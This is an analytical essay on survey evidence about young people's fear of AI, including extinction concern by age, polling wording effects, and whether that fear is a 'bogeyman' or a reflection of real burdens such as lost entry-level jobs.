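Almost all of this evidence is American, and American Gen Z is unusually worried. In July and August 2025 the polling firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets and asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were. The table uses figures from GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* to group the markets by the share of Gen Z who answered "very serious".

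| Share of Gen Z answering "very serious" | Markets |
|---|---|
| 39–40% | United States, India, Indonesia, South Africa |
| 30–34% | Kenya, Australia, Mexico, Poland, Britain, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Argentina |
| 25–29% | Colombia, Peru, Nigeria, Canada, Turkey, Egypt |
| 19–24% | Germany, Brazil, South Korea, Portugal, Spain, Morocco, Vietnam, Hong Kong |
| 12–18% | France, Sweden, Netherlands, China, Italy, Thailand, Japan |

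The figure was 40% in the United States and 13% in China. Among the European countries, worry was most common in Britain (30%) and Poland (31%) and much less common in Germany (24%), France (18%) and Italy (13%).

GlobeScan doesn't say how many Gen Z respondents it had in each market. The average sample was about 970 people, so if a fifth were Gen Z, the margin of error on the American figure would be about 7 points. The difference between the United States and China is far larger than that, but the one between the United States and Britain is borderline. Counting only the strongest answer also makes countries harder to compare, because people in some countries are more reluctant to pick the end of a scale. A low figure for Japan or China may partly reflect that. In poorer countries, an online survey will have overrepresented people with more money and education.

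GlobeScan connects the American figure to worries about jobs and economic opportunity, and mentions the University of Arizona graduates who booed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. But its question didn't specify the dangers, so a respondent could have been thinking about layoffs, deepfakes or killer robots.

The tone of the press doesn't explain the ranking well. Piper and Pearman found the most negative coverage of AI in North America and far less in India, yet young Indians were as worried as young Americans, and young Canadians were much less worried (27%). Their study covered only English-language outlets, which many young Indians don't read.

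GlobeScan's analysis also covers only Gen Z, so it can't show whether young people elsewhere have become as worried as their elders, as they have in the United States. The survey by Cave and colleagues could serve as a starting point for Britain, because its youngest respondents were the least likely to expect AI to make them obsolete, but nobody seems to have repeated the question since.

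## 2023 to 2026: How many people expect AI to end humanity, by age

GlobeScan asked people about "the dangers of artificial intelligence" without specifying which. Since April 2023, American pollsters have asked directly whether AI could end the human race. At first, adults under 30 were twice as likely as people over 65 to worry that it could. By the spring of 2026 the two groups were about equally worried, so young people don't stand out on extinction as they do on the environment.

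### Young and old on extinction

The table compares the two age groups in three YouGov polls. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about the end of humanity in general, then about nine possible causes, including AI. The 2025 figures come from YouGov's question to 1,128 citizens about likely causes of extinction, and the 2026 figures come from YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099. "Concerned" means very or somewhat concerned.

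| Date | Answer | All | 18–29 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7–11, 2023 | Concerned about the end of the human race from any cause | 43% | 62% | 29% | 33 |
| April 7–11, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| August 14–16, 2025 | Named AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | 21% | 11% | 10 |
| August 14–16, 2025 | Named climate change among up to three likeliest causes | 34% | 49% | 26% | 23 |
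| March 31–April 2, 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | 43% | 44% | −1 |

The age gap of 2023 had little to do with AI in particular. It was slightly wider for extinction from any cause. Thirty percent of under-30s thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people over 65. The gap was about as wide for climate change, an asteroid impact and an alien invasion as it was for AI, but there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. Young adults seem to have been more ready to believe that the world might end, whether from AI or from several other causes.

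In 2025, young and old people again differed much more on climate change than on AI. Under-30s named AI about as often as a pandemic (20%). People over 65 named it slightly less often than bees dying out (15%).

The gap in concern between people under 30 and people over 65 then vanished, as concern fell by 17 points in the younger group and rose by 14 in the older one. Chance is unlikely to explain this 31-point change. In the 2026 survey, 282 people under 30 and 209 over 65 answered the question, and the margin of error on the gap is 11.5 points, given the design effect implied by YouGov's weights (about 1.65). If the 2023 poll had about 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 17 points.

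In the 2023 poll, YouGov first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then skipped the question about concern for the 10% who called it impossible. In 2026 it asked everyone about their concern, near the end of a long series of questions about AI. Skipping that 10% probably doesn't explain the 2023 age gap, because YouGov's first poll that April, which asked everyone, also found that older people were much less concerned. It is harder to rule out that answering so many questions about AI in 2026 raised concern more among older people than younger ones.

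In 2026, under-30s were less likely than people over 65 to be "not at all concerned" (8% against 17%) and more likely to be unsure (22% against 15%). They were not more worried about the danger, however.

In Pew Research Center's surveys, concern about AI in daily life rose by 13 points among under-30s between 2023 and 2026, while YouGov's figure for extinction fell in the same age group. The two organizations recruit people differently, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against the idea that fear of extinction drove the rise in general concern.

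YouGov's volunteer panel may understate young adults' pessimism relative to that of older adults. In the 2026 survey, 44% of each group expected AI to affect society negatively, whereas Pew found a 13-point gap on a similar question that February. CBS News (2026), which also used YouGov's panel, found that 57% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of people over 65. Two months earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found Gen Z the most pessimistic generation about jobs.

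If the panel also understates the extinction gap by 13 points, the true gap in 2026 would be about 12 points. This correction is crude, but even the corrected gap would be far smaller than the 32-point gap between young and old on the environment in the Annenberg survey.

### The national figure since 2023

YouGov has asked Americans about AI ending the human race at least seven times. It asked 20,810 adults at the start of April 2023. That November, it asked 1,989 (YouGov, 2023). The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the March and June 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025).

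| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |

Concern about extinction fell by about ten points after the first warnings, then returned almost to where it started. The rise from 36% to 45% is larger than chance would usually produce, since samples of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly four points. General concern about AI on Pew's question stayed between 50% and 52% throughout, so fear of extinction can rise and fall without changing how people feel about AI overall.

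It is unclear why concern dipped. Newspapers gave extinction the most prominence in spring 2023, and people may have worried less as warnings became less frequent, but the figure was still 43% that November. These national figures don't show when the age gap closed.

YouGov collected the latest figure in the table five months before warnings from Anthropic employees made headlines in September 2026, so it can't reflect them. The poll for Politico that month found that 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or saw a significant risk of it. That poll asked how large the risk was, while YouGov asks how concerned people are, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the year's incidents changed people's minds. Repeating YouGov's question would be a better test, but a rise of five or six points would still be weak evidence, since concern rose by six points between March and June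 2025 without such incidents.

YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 5% of Britons named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. AI was the only cause that more people named than the year before. But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime was about one in ten, no higher than a year earlier. The warnings seem to have changed which cause people thought of without making more people expect extinction.

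### Why the answers differ by tens of points

In 2025, YouGov polled similar numbers of Americans about AI and human extinction twice, about seven weeks apart, and got very different results.

| | June 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | Which of these are the most likely to cause human extinction? |
| How people could answer | A level of concern about AI | Up to three of 11 listed causes, "other" or "don't know" |
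| Respondents | 1,112 | 1,128 |
| Result for AI | 43% | 16% |

In June, people could say they were concerned about AI whatever they thought of other dangers. In August, they could pick only a limited number of dangers, so someone who thought AI quite likely to end humanity, but nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic even more likely to, had no picks left for AI. The 16% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people think AI could cause extinction. It is better evidence of how AI ranks against other dangers, among which it came fifth.

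Changing the alternative on offer can change answers about AI policy just as much. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches to AI. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 63% chose a ban on building more powerful systems when the only other option was no regulation, but 21% chose the ban when the other option was mandatory safety measures.

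In an April 2023 poll, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and about as many, 46%, were concerned about it. One might expect a larger gap, because people can worry about a terrible event even if they think it unlikely. In the same poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some of those who thought it likely but weren't concerned may have believed that worrying about God's will was pointless, or that the end would be welcome.

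The Argument, an online magazine, also used the word "likely" when it polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. This is much lower than YouGov's 44%, but it doesn't necessarily mean that belief fell over three years, because The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adult citizens and the two questionnaires differed in other ways.

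One difference may be the timescale people had in mind. Before asking about AI, YouGov asked respondents whether humanity would end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. Of those respondents, 18% expected the end within 10 years and 51% within 1,000. Someone who imagines AI destroying humanity thousands of years from now can call that likely without being alarmed. A question that says "in your lifetime" would exclude such answers.

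Some people also seem willing to express concern about almost anything a pollster names. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes the poll listed. More people were concerned about extinction caused by AI (46%) or nuclear weapons (66%) than about extinction itself (43%). This would be impossible if concern followed probability, because extinction from any cause is still extinction. YouGov calls it an example of the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. A milder explanation is that naming a cause reminds people of something they were already worried about.

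In 2026, surveys again found a smaller share of people concerned that "a technology" would end the human race than that AI would, although AI is a technology. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found 41% concerned about a technology, and a survey a month later found 45% concerned about AI. That difference is within the margin of error, but the gap was larger among Republicans, with 37% concerned about a technology and 48% about AI. Some of them may not have been thinking of AI when they answered the first question.

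Smaller changes in wording can have little effect. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the fears of the technology leaders who had signed the pause letter, and 60% with both those fears and the critics' reply.

### Harvard undergraduates and the "global priority" question

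Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 for the Harvard Undergraduate Association. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed.

The Harvard survey seems to contradict YouGov's 2023 finding that the young were more worried about extinction, but Harvard undergraduates are poor evidence about young people in general. They are selected for academic success, and many of their classmates hope to work in technology or finance. Chance can't explain the 30-point difference, since a random sample of 273 would have a margin of error of about six points. The surveys were also about a year apart, and YouGov's national figure for concern about extinction was lower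 by the end of 2024.

Agreeing with the statement is also different from being concerned. A student may think extinction possible but want governments to deal with climate change first. Another may think the chance tiny and still agree, because the statement doesn't specify the size of the risk. The answer options could matter too, since a neutral option lets people avoid agreeing or disagreeing, and Kestin and Soares don't report whether the two earlier surveys had one. They warn that the students' views may not generalize. The result suggests that one group of well-informed young people was not especially alarmed in 2024.

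Statements that people can only agree or disagree with also tend to attract agreement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of June 2026, 84% of likely voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should address it. Because the statement combined two claims, someone who only wanted Congress to be careful could have agreed without expecting anyone to lose control. Losing control also isn't necessarily permanent, so the 84% can't be counted as people who see AI as an existential threat.

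A larger survey of young people asked about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, rather than extinction. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Young voters emphasized the risk of superintelligence less than voters overall did, and AI's effects on the environment much more. Both groups worried most about misinformation and about people relying on AI and thinking less for themselves. This agrees with YouGov's 2026 result that the young are not unusually worried about the most extreme danger, although someone can expect superintelligence without expecting it to kill anyone.

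### Belief in extinction without votes to match

Although 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction by AI was likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't give AI that importance. This leaves about 2% who did both, so the share of believers who made AI a top issue was

$$\frac{27 - 25}{27} \approx 7\%$$

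Among everyone else, the share was about $(6 - 2)/73 \approx 5\%$. These figures come from small differences between rounded numbers and could be off by a few points. Still, people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as an important election issue.

The headline's "don't care" overstates the result. People could pick only two issues, so a voter who left AI out may still worry about extinction. The Yale Youth Poll instead showed voters pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. If every issue appears equally often, the average issue wins half of its pairings. AI won 24% of its pairings, and the cost of living won 84%. The Yale students listed seven issues that young voters chose much more often than voters overall, including housing, climate change and abortion, but not AI.

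Jain thinks the danger seems theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 didn't show how badly the decision would damage Republicans, and opinion moved after the ruling. The Argument's poll gives his view some support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and his colleagues consider the most exposed to AI already. The comparison is weaker for extinction, because women knew what an abortion ban would mean for them, while nobody has experienced anything like human extinction. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worries that it would take a crisis to make AI an important issue to voters.

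Another explanation is that many people who call extinction likely don't really expect it. Ticking "likely" on a survey takes little effort, and the quarter of Americans who were concerned about aliens in 2023 presumably didn't act on that concern. If this is right, the 27% includes people with only a vague sense that AI might go badly, whom one wouldn't expect to vote on it. The 7% and 5% are nearly identical, which fits this explanation slightly better than Jain's, since people who believe in even a distant danger ought to be somewhat more interested in AI than others.

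Voters may also take extinction seriously but see no way to vote on it. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 52% of Kamala Harris voters and 47% of Donald Trump voters were concerned about AI ending humanity. Because both sides share this fear, it gives voters little reason to prefer either candidate unless the candidates propose different remedies. Climate change divides these voters more. In the August 2025 poll, 60% of Harris voters and 12% of Trump voters named it as a likely cause of extinction, and the parties openly disagree about climate policy.

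Pollsters could distinguish between these explanations by asking people for the percentage chance that AI will end humanity within a stated period, and asking the same people again a few weeks later. People who hold a real belief should give roughly the same number both times, while those who answered on impulse would often change it. Pollsters could also ask whether any candidate's policy would reduce the danger. If believers mostly said no, that would help explain why they don't vote on the issue.

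## 2025 to 2026: Is AI a bogeyman left by older generations' failures?

People who tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity, then vote on the cost of living, may be worried about something other than AI. The bogeyman claim is based on that suspicion. According to this claim, adults have passed on to the young a fear of AI that hides problems older generations caused or left unsolved, such as climate change, expensive housing, student debt and a shortage of good jobs.

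People often confuse the bogeyman claim with a different complaint, the burden claim, which is that AI is itself one more burden older people are imposing on the young. A 22-year-old who fears AI is afraid of the wrong thing if the bogeyman claim is right, but she has good reason to be afraid, at least for her career, if the burden claim is right. Older people are frightened of AI according to the bogeyman claim, but are promoting it according to the burden claim. Someone could accept the bogeyman claim about extinction and the burden claim about jobs, but evidence for one wouldn't be evidence for the other.

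### How a technology panic works

The bogeyman claim borrows from research on earlier scares. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans had owned 6,000 radios in 1922, and by 1940 they owned 44 million. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, asks why people forgot their fear of radio but went on to have much the same fear of comic books, television, video games and social media. She names the pattern after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll a boulder up a hill forever, and divides it into four stages:

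1. Panic creation. People see a new technology as a force that changes society by itself and that nobody can steer. They link it to a trend that already worries them, such as teenage depression, and editors, politicians and other respected figures call it a threat.
2. Political outsourcing. Politicians win attention by standing up to the industry but leave scientists to find the solutions.
3. Wheel reinvention. Scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the broad questions that earlier researchers asked about radio.
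4. No progress, then a new panic. The evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology becomes popular, and the worry moves on to that.

Older generations' failures are part of the second stage. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped bring about laws restricting them, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Orben quotes the scholar J. A. Anderson, who wrote that such panics let politicians avoid the harder issues of racial justice, economic opportunity and education.

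Orben's account fits young people's fear of AI only loosely, though. She was writing before ChatGPT about adults who worried for children, and she notes that the critics in such panics tend to think they are immune. A graduate who fears that AI will take her job, by contrast, is worried about herself. None of the panics Orben describes was about human survival, either.

Orben also doesn't conclude that people should ignore such worries, because she thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology. Because a technology becomes hard to control once everyone depends on it, she suggests that governments decide early, watch the results and correct their mistakes.

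### AI doom as the latest false alarm

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley apply the idea of a panic to AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), written for the Abundance Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes new technologies. Their main worry is that fear will lead to rules that block useful inventions. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. That definition would also cover an intense response to a technology that really was about to kill people, so calling a fear a technopanic doesn't show that it is mistaken. They also say that the label doesn't mean the technology is harmless.

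They list some signs of technopanic in a piece of writing:

- religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*
- calls for sweeping controls
- silence about the costs of those controls

An argument is weaker if it doesn't mention costs. The religious language and the films are matters of style, and a sound warning could contain both. Anyone who believed the danger was real would presumably call for strong controls, whether or not they were right.

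James Lewis goes much further in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization. He calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, and says the earlier ones, such as predictions of world famine and overpopulation, all proved wrong. He traces the fear to nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology that has threatened humanity's existence, and to the films they inspired. He also blames a loss of faith in democratic societies' ability to manage change, after failures such as the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East. Lewis thinks the real problems with AI are sharing the wealth it creates and helping people into new jobs, and that talk of apocalypse helps with neither.

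This is the closest any of these writers comes to the bogeyman claim, though Lewis doesn't discuss the young. It is a weak argument about extinction, because nobody would be left to list a correct prediction of it. The failed predictions of famine are better evidence that people exaggerate. But another of his examples, a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, was closer than he suggests. He gives Covid's toll as 7 million, roughly the number of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone.

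Lewis assumes that the warnings about AI are wrong and asks only why people make them. "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," he writes.

### What young people feared before AI

*Gen Z Risk Perceptions*, by Rubin, a professor of justice studies at Montclair State University in New Jersey, is based on 50 interviews with members of Gen Z in the northeastern United States in 2022 and 2023. The interviewees described mass shootings, climate change, Covid, racism, lost abortion rights and student debt. Two women expressed "an overwhelming, overarching sense of doom and dread". Many felt that older people dismissed them, and Rubin concludes that they felt abandoned by earlier generations, who had done little about guns or the climate.

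Chatbots were new when Rubin did his interviews, and he didn't ask about AI or report any findings on it. He found interviewees through personal networks, so the sample doesn't represent the generation. Even so, the interviews support part of the bogeyman claim. At least some young people already expected disaster, and blamed their elders for it, before AI became a major topic. They could easily have come to see AI as another such disaster.

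The interviews cast some doubt on the rest of the claim. A bogeyman is supposed to hide the real problem, but these young people talked at length about guns, debt and the climate without any fear of AI prompting them.

### AI as another cost

Lichtenberg (2026) makes a version of the burden claim in the Fortune article *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational*. He interprets young people's anger about AI as a judgment on colleges, employers and the federal government. He argues that colleges failed to teach students to use AI; 42% of college students told Gallup that their school discouraged its use, and another 11% said their school banned it. He also argues that employers stopped hiring beginners. He cites a Harvard working paper that found that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI, mostly because they froze new positions rather than because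 they fired people. The federal government, he says, has no serious plan for retraining workers.

He also gives the other side on jobs. Some economists think companies are correcting for overhiring in 2021, and nearly 60% of hiring managers reportedly use AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway.

Lichtenberg is less careful with Gallup's data on mood. He writes that young people feel worse about AI the more they engage with it, because excitement and hope fell further among daily users than among non-users. But daily users were still far more positive than non-users in 2026. Excitement fell 18 points among daily users. Only 4% of non-users were excited in 2026, so a fall that large would have required at least 22% of them to be excited a year earlier. They probably had less enthusiasm to lose. Gallup also didn't ask people why they were angry, so the "verdict" is Lichtenberg's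 interpretation.

In *AI: Revenge of the old (again)*, the media scholar David Gauntlett (2026) is angrier. He writes that privileged people over 50 bought property when it was cheap, pulled the ladder up behind them, and are now telling the young to welcome AI as well. He thinks AI harms human art, careful thought and the environment, and that the billionaires who own it won't share the wealth. If colleges taught AI, employers hired beginners and Washington paid for retraining, Lichtenberg's complaint would largely go away, but Gauntlett's would not, because he objects to the technology itself. Neither of them discusses human extinction.

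Gauntlett's complaint about "the old" is slightly off target, because the people who promote AI to the young stand out more for their wealth and position than for their age. Sam Altman, for example, is a Millennial, born in 1985. Americans over 65 are also about as concerned about AI as under-30s are. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), only 5% of Americans thought the people and organizations leading AI's development represented their interests.

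### The booing at graduations

Events at American graduation ceremonies in May 2026 prompted Gauntlett's essay. Michigan Public and Hollingsworth and Gecker (2026), in *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, describe five ceremonies where audiences booed.

| Ceremony | Speaker | What students booed |
|---|---|---|
| University of Central Florida, May 8 | Gloria Caulfield, real estate executive | Calling AI "the next industrial revolution" |
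| Middle Tennessee State University, May 9 | Scott Borchetta, record executive | Saying that AI was rewriting music production, and "Deal with it" |
| University of Arizona, May 15 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Repeated passages on AI's effect on work and daily life |
| Glendale Community College, mid-May | Tiffany Hernandez, college president | Explaining that an AI system was reading out the graduates' names, some of them wrongly |
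| Marquette University, May | Chris Duffey of the software company Adobe | His message about innovation, after a petition against him |

The students who spoke to reporters talked mostly about work. ClickOrlando's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI?* (2026) attributes the boos from arts and humanities graduates at Central Florida to worry about jobs. Sami Wargo, who booed at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without success. Many of the ads asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned her from using it. Olivia Malone, who graduated from Arizona, complained that the university penalized students for using AI, then chose a champion of AI to address them.

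Others had wider objections. Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate in Denver, mentioned harm to the planet and to minority neighborhoods. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, thought AI was making billionaires richer. She also came close to the burden claim when she said of AI's effect on jobs, "I don't think that older generations are necessarily in our shoes". None of the students quoted in these two reports mentioned human extinction.

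Schmidt made something like both claims in his speech. Mint's *Boos, shouts and a Google billionaire* (2026) reports that he told the graduates their generation feared that "the machines are coming", that jobs were evaporating, that the climate was breaking, and that they were "inheriting a mess that you did not create". He called the fear rational, but he didn't reassure them when he went on to say that AI would shape the world whatever they did. That claim is close to the belief in an unstoppable technology that Orben puts at the start of a panic.

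The Arizona booing was about more than AI. HNGN's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) reports that campus groups had planned a protest and collected more than 1,200 signatures against Schmidt. Besides his support for large AI projects, they cited a lawsuit in which a former partner accuses him of sexual assault and harassment, allegations he denies. Flyers urged the audience to boo or turn their backs.

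Five ceremonies are also few in a country with thousands of colleges, and a video can't show what share of the audience booed. At Carnegie Mellon University, which is known for computer science, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia told graduates that AI would favor young people entering work. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Google CEO Relentlessly Booed by Students Over AI Comments at Arizona Commencement* contrasts that speech with the scene in Arizona. The boos show that some graduates resented hearing AI praised that day. Polls are better evidence of how common the resentment is. In the 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects.

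### Young people who take the danger literally

Some young campaigners do think AI could threaten human survival. The best known is Sneha Revanur, who founded the group Encode in July 2020, while she was in high school. Encode first focused on harm that AI was already doing, for instance in criminal justice. In May 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and said in the introduction that Revanur was now particularly concerned about existential-scale risks from future AI. Qureshi credits Encode with helping to pass safety laws for the most advanced AI in California and New York. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy came to his home while he was at dinner.

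Encode's history doesn't fit well with the claim that fear of AI is a bogeyman that hides other problems. The group has also worked to make it a crime to share deepfake pornography, and when CNBC Make It asked Revanur about the graduation boos, she talked about how hard it was to find an entry-level job. Some of Encode's funding came from adults, which could support the bogeyman claim. Quach (2024), in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers*, reports that groups connected to Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, helped to fund it. But that funding doesn't explain why a teenager started the group.

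Ava Smithing of the Young People's Alliance campaigns on similar issues. She and Revanur appeared together on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *The Future According to Gen Z* (2026). Its introduction lists Gen Z's worries as job security, letting machines do their thinking, AI's energy use and, most of all, having no say in the future. If that is right, wanting a say may connect the two claims, since a person can want one whether she expects AI to kill her or to take her job.

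Older people who work on AI also say the danger is literal. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When Fortune (2026) asked her for the odds, she said "It's not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess, but she thought it would be irresponsible not to discuss the risk. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. These are personal judgments, and they could be far apart, since "not zero" could mean one in a million.

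### Why a fear's origin doesn't settle whether it is true

Even if Lewis is right that fear of AI grew out of nuclear weapons, bad wars and Hollywood, the danger could still be real. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council openly confuses the origin of the fear with whether the danger is real. It argues that warnings of an AI apocalypse resemble older religious prophecies, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But people also prophesied plagues for centuries, and plagues did happen, so the resemblance doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

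Probability shows exactly how much an origin story can do. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and let $F$ be the fact that many people fear it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H\mid F)}{P(\lnot H\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid \lnot H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)}$$

The middle ratio compares how likely the fear would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if it weren't. If films and distrust would have frightened people equally either way, the ratio is 1, and the fear is not evidence. The last ratio, which depends on everything else one knows about AI, doesn't change. Someone who gave $H$ a 5% chance on technical grounds should still give it 5% after learning that most people got the idea from *The Terminator*.

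Explaining where a fear came from is a good reply to "everyone is worried, so there must be something in it", but it doesn't answer an argument about AI itself. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote two such arguments as examples of extreme rhetoric. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous because it was very competent and had goals that conflicted with ours, even if it wasn't evil or conscious. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that people will have incentives to hand more and more power to systems nobody can reliably control. A critic could dispute whether AI systems will have such goals, or whether people would give up control so easily, but where Tegmark or Hendrycks got the idea doesn't matter to either question.

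Where a belief comes from matters more when people rely on someone else's judgment. A student who believes in the danger because Hinton does has reason to care how he came to believe it, just as she has reason to care that Ibrahim's employer sells AI.

Politicians may also use a real danger to avoid other problems, as a government can use a war to distract voters from a scandal. Showing that this has happened with AI would require finding a housing or climate bill that lawmakers set aside to focus on AI.

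### What the polls say about each claim

If fear of AI stood in for a wider distrust, it should be strongest among people who distrust institutions and expect the worst in general. YouGov's 2023 poll fits this, since under-30s were more worried than older people about humanity ending from almost any cause. Later polls don't fit, because by 2026 concern about AI ending humanity had fallen sharply among under-30s, although their job market had not improved and their general concern about AI had grown. If that fear stood in for worries about jobs and debt, it should have increased.

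Comparisons between groups also don't support a link between distrust of government and fear of AI. Republicans usually trust the federal government more when a Republican is president, yet in 2026 Trump voters were nearly as concerned about extinction as Harris voters. In GlobeScan's survey, young people in India and Indonesia, where trust in government is generally high, were among the most worried about AI's dangers, while those in Japan, where trust is low, were among the least worried. Comparisons of large groups could still miss such a link among individuals.

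The evidence also doesn't support the idea that adults passed their fear of AI down to the young. In 2023, young people were more worried than older people that AI could cause human extinction, and older people later caught up. General concern about AI started higher among older people, but between 2024 and 2026 it fell among Americans aged 50 to 64, the age of many young adults' parents, while it rose among the young.

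Panic theory predicts that fear will fade as people get used to a technology. The study *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* supports this, finding that people with personal experience of a new technology were less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* suggests that some concerns about AI may subside, as worries about privacy did after portable cameras arrived. Gallup's finding that daily users of AI are less anxious than non-users also seems to fit this prediction, although the reason may be that anxious people avoid AI.

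Young adults use chatbots the most, but they have become more worried about AI. Most of Gallup's respondents expected it to make learning harder. Adults usually say this about the young during a technology panic, but here young people, many of whom have used chatbots for homework, are saying it about themselves.

Fear of extinction faded for a while. The introduction to an interview with Nate Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), describes a public that began using AI for work and birthday parties and moved on. YouGov's national figure dipped but had recovered by spring 2026. In Orben's cycle, worry about a technology ends when a newer one replaces it, and nothing has replaced AI. Using today's chatbots may not reassure people much about extinction anyway, since the warnings concern much more capable systems.

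If the burden claim is right, fear should follow events, especially those that hurt the young. The timing fits. Unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 was 5.6% in March 2026, against 4.2% for all workers, according to CNBC Make It, and worry among under-30s had risen sharply since 2024. But two trends that rise together over two years are weak evidence that one caused the other. The accidents and attacks involving AI agents in the summer of 2026 can't explain the rise in worry, because most of it came before them.

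The Axios youth poll seems to weaken the burden claim, because most young adults in it knew nobody whom AI had replaced. But this is what one would expect if Lichtenberg is right that companies mostly stopped creating junior jobs, since nobody is laid off from a job that was never advertised. Pollsters could check whether the missing jobs cause the fear by comparing young job seekers with employed young people in the same occupation.

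### Questions for a better survey

Pollsters don't seem to have asked young people where their fear of AI came from or whom they blame for it. A survey could ask where they first heard that AI might end humanity (from a parent, a teacher, a friend, a film or a news story) and whether they blame AI companies, politicians, older people in general or nobody. Memory is unreliable, but if a large share named parents or teachers, that would support the idea that adults passed the fear on.

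The same survey should measure trust in institutions, worry about an unrelated danger such as an asteroid strike, and use of AI. If distrust and worry about asteroids predicted fear of extinction by AI much better than any belief about AI did, the bogeyman claim would look considerably stronger.

Pollsters could test this more directly with a small experiment. They would ask a random half of respondents about rent, debt, jobs and the climate before asking about AI, and ask the other half about AI first. If AI is a stand-in for those problems, people who have just had the chance to complain about them should report less fear of AI. The earlier questions might instead make people gloomy and raise their fear of everything, so the survey should also ask both groups about asteroids afterwards. If the first group reported less fear of AI but not of asteroids, some of the fear of AI was probably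 about those other problems.
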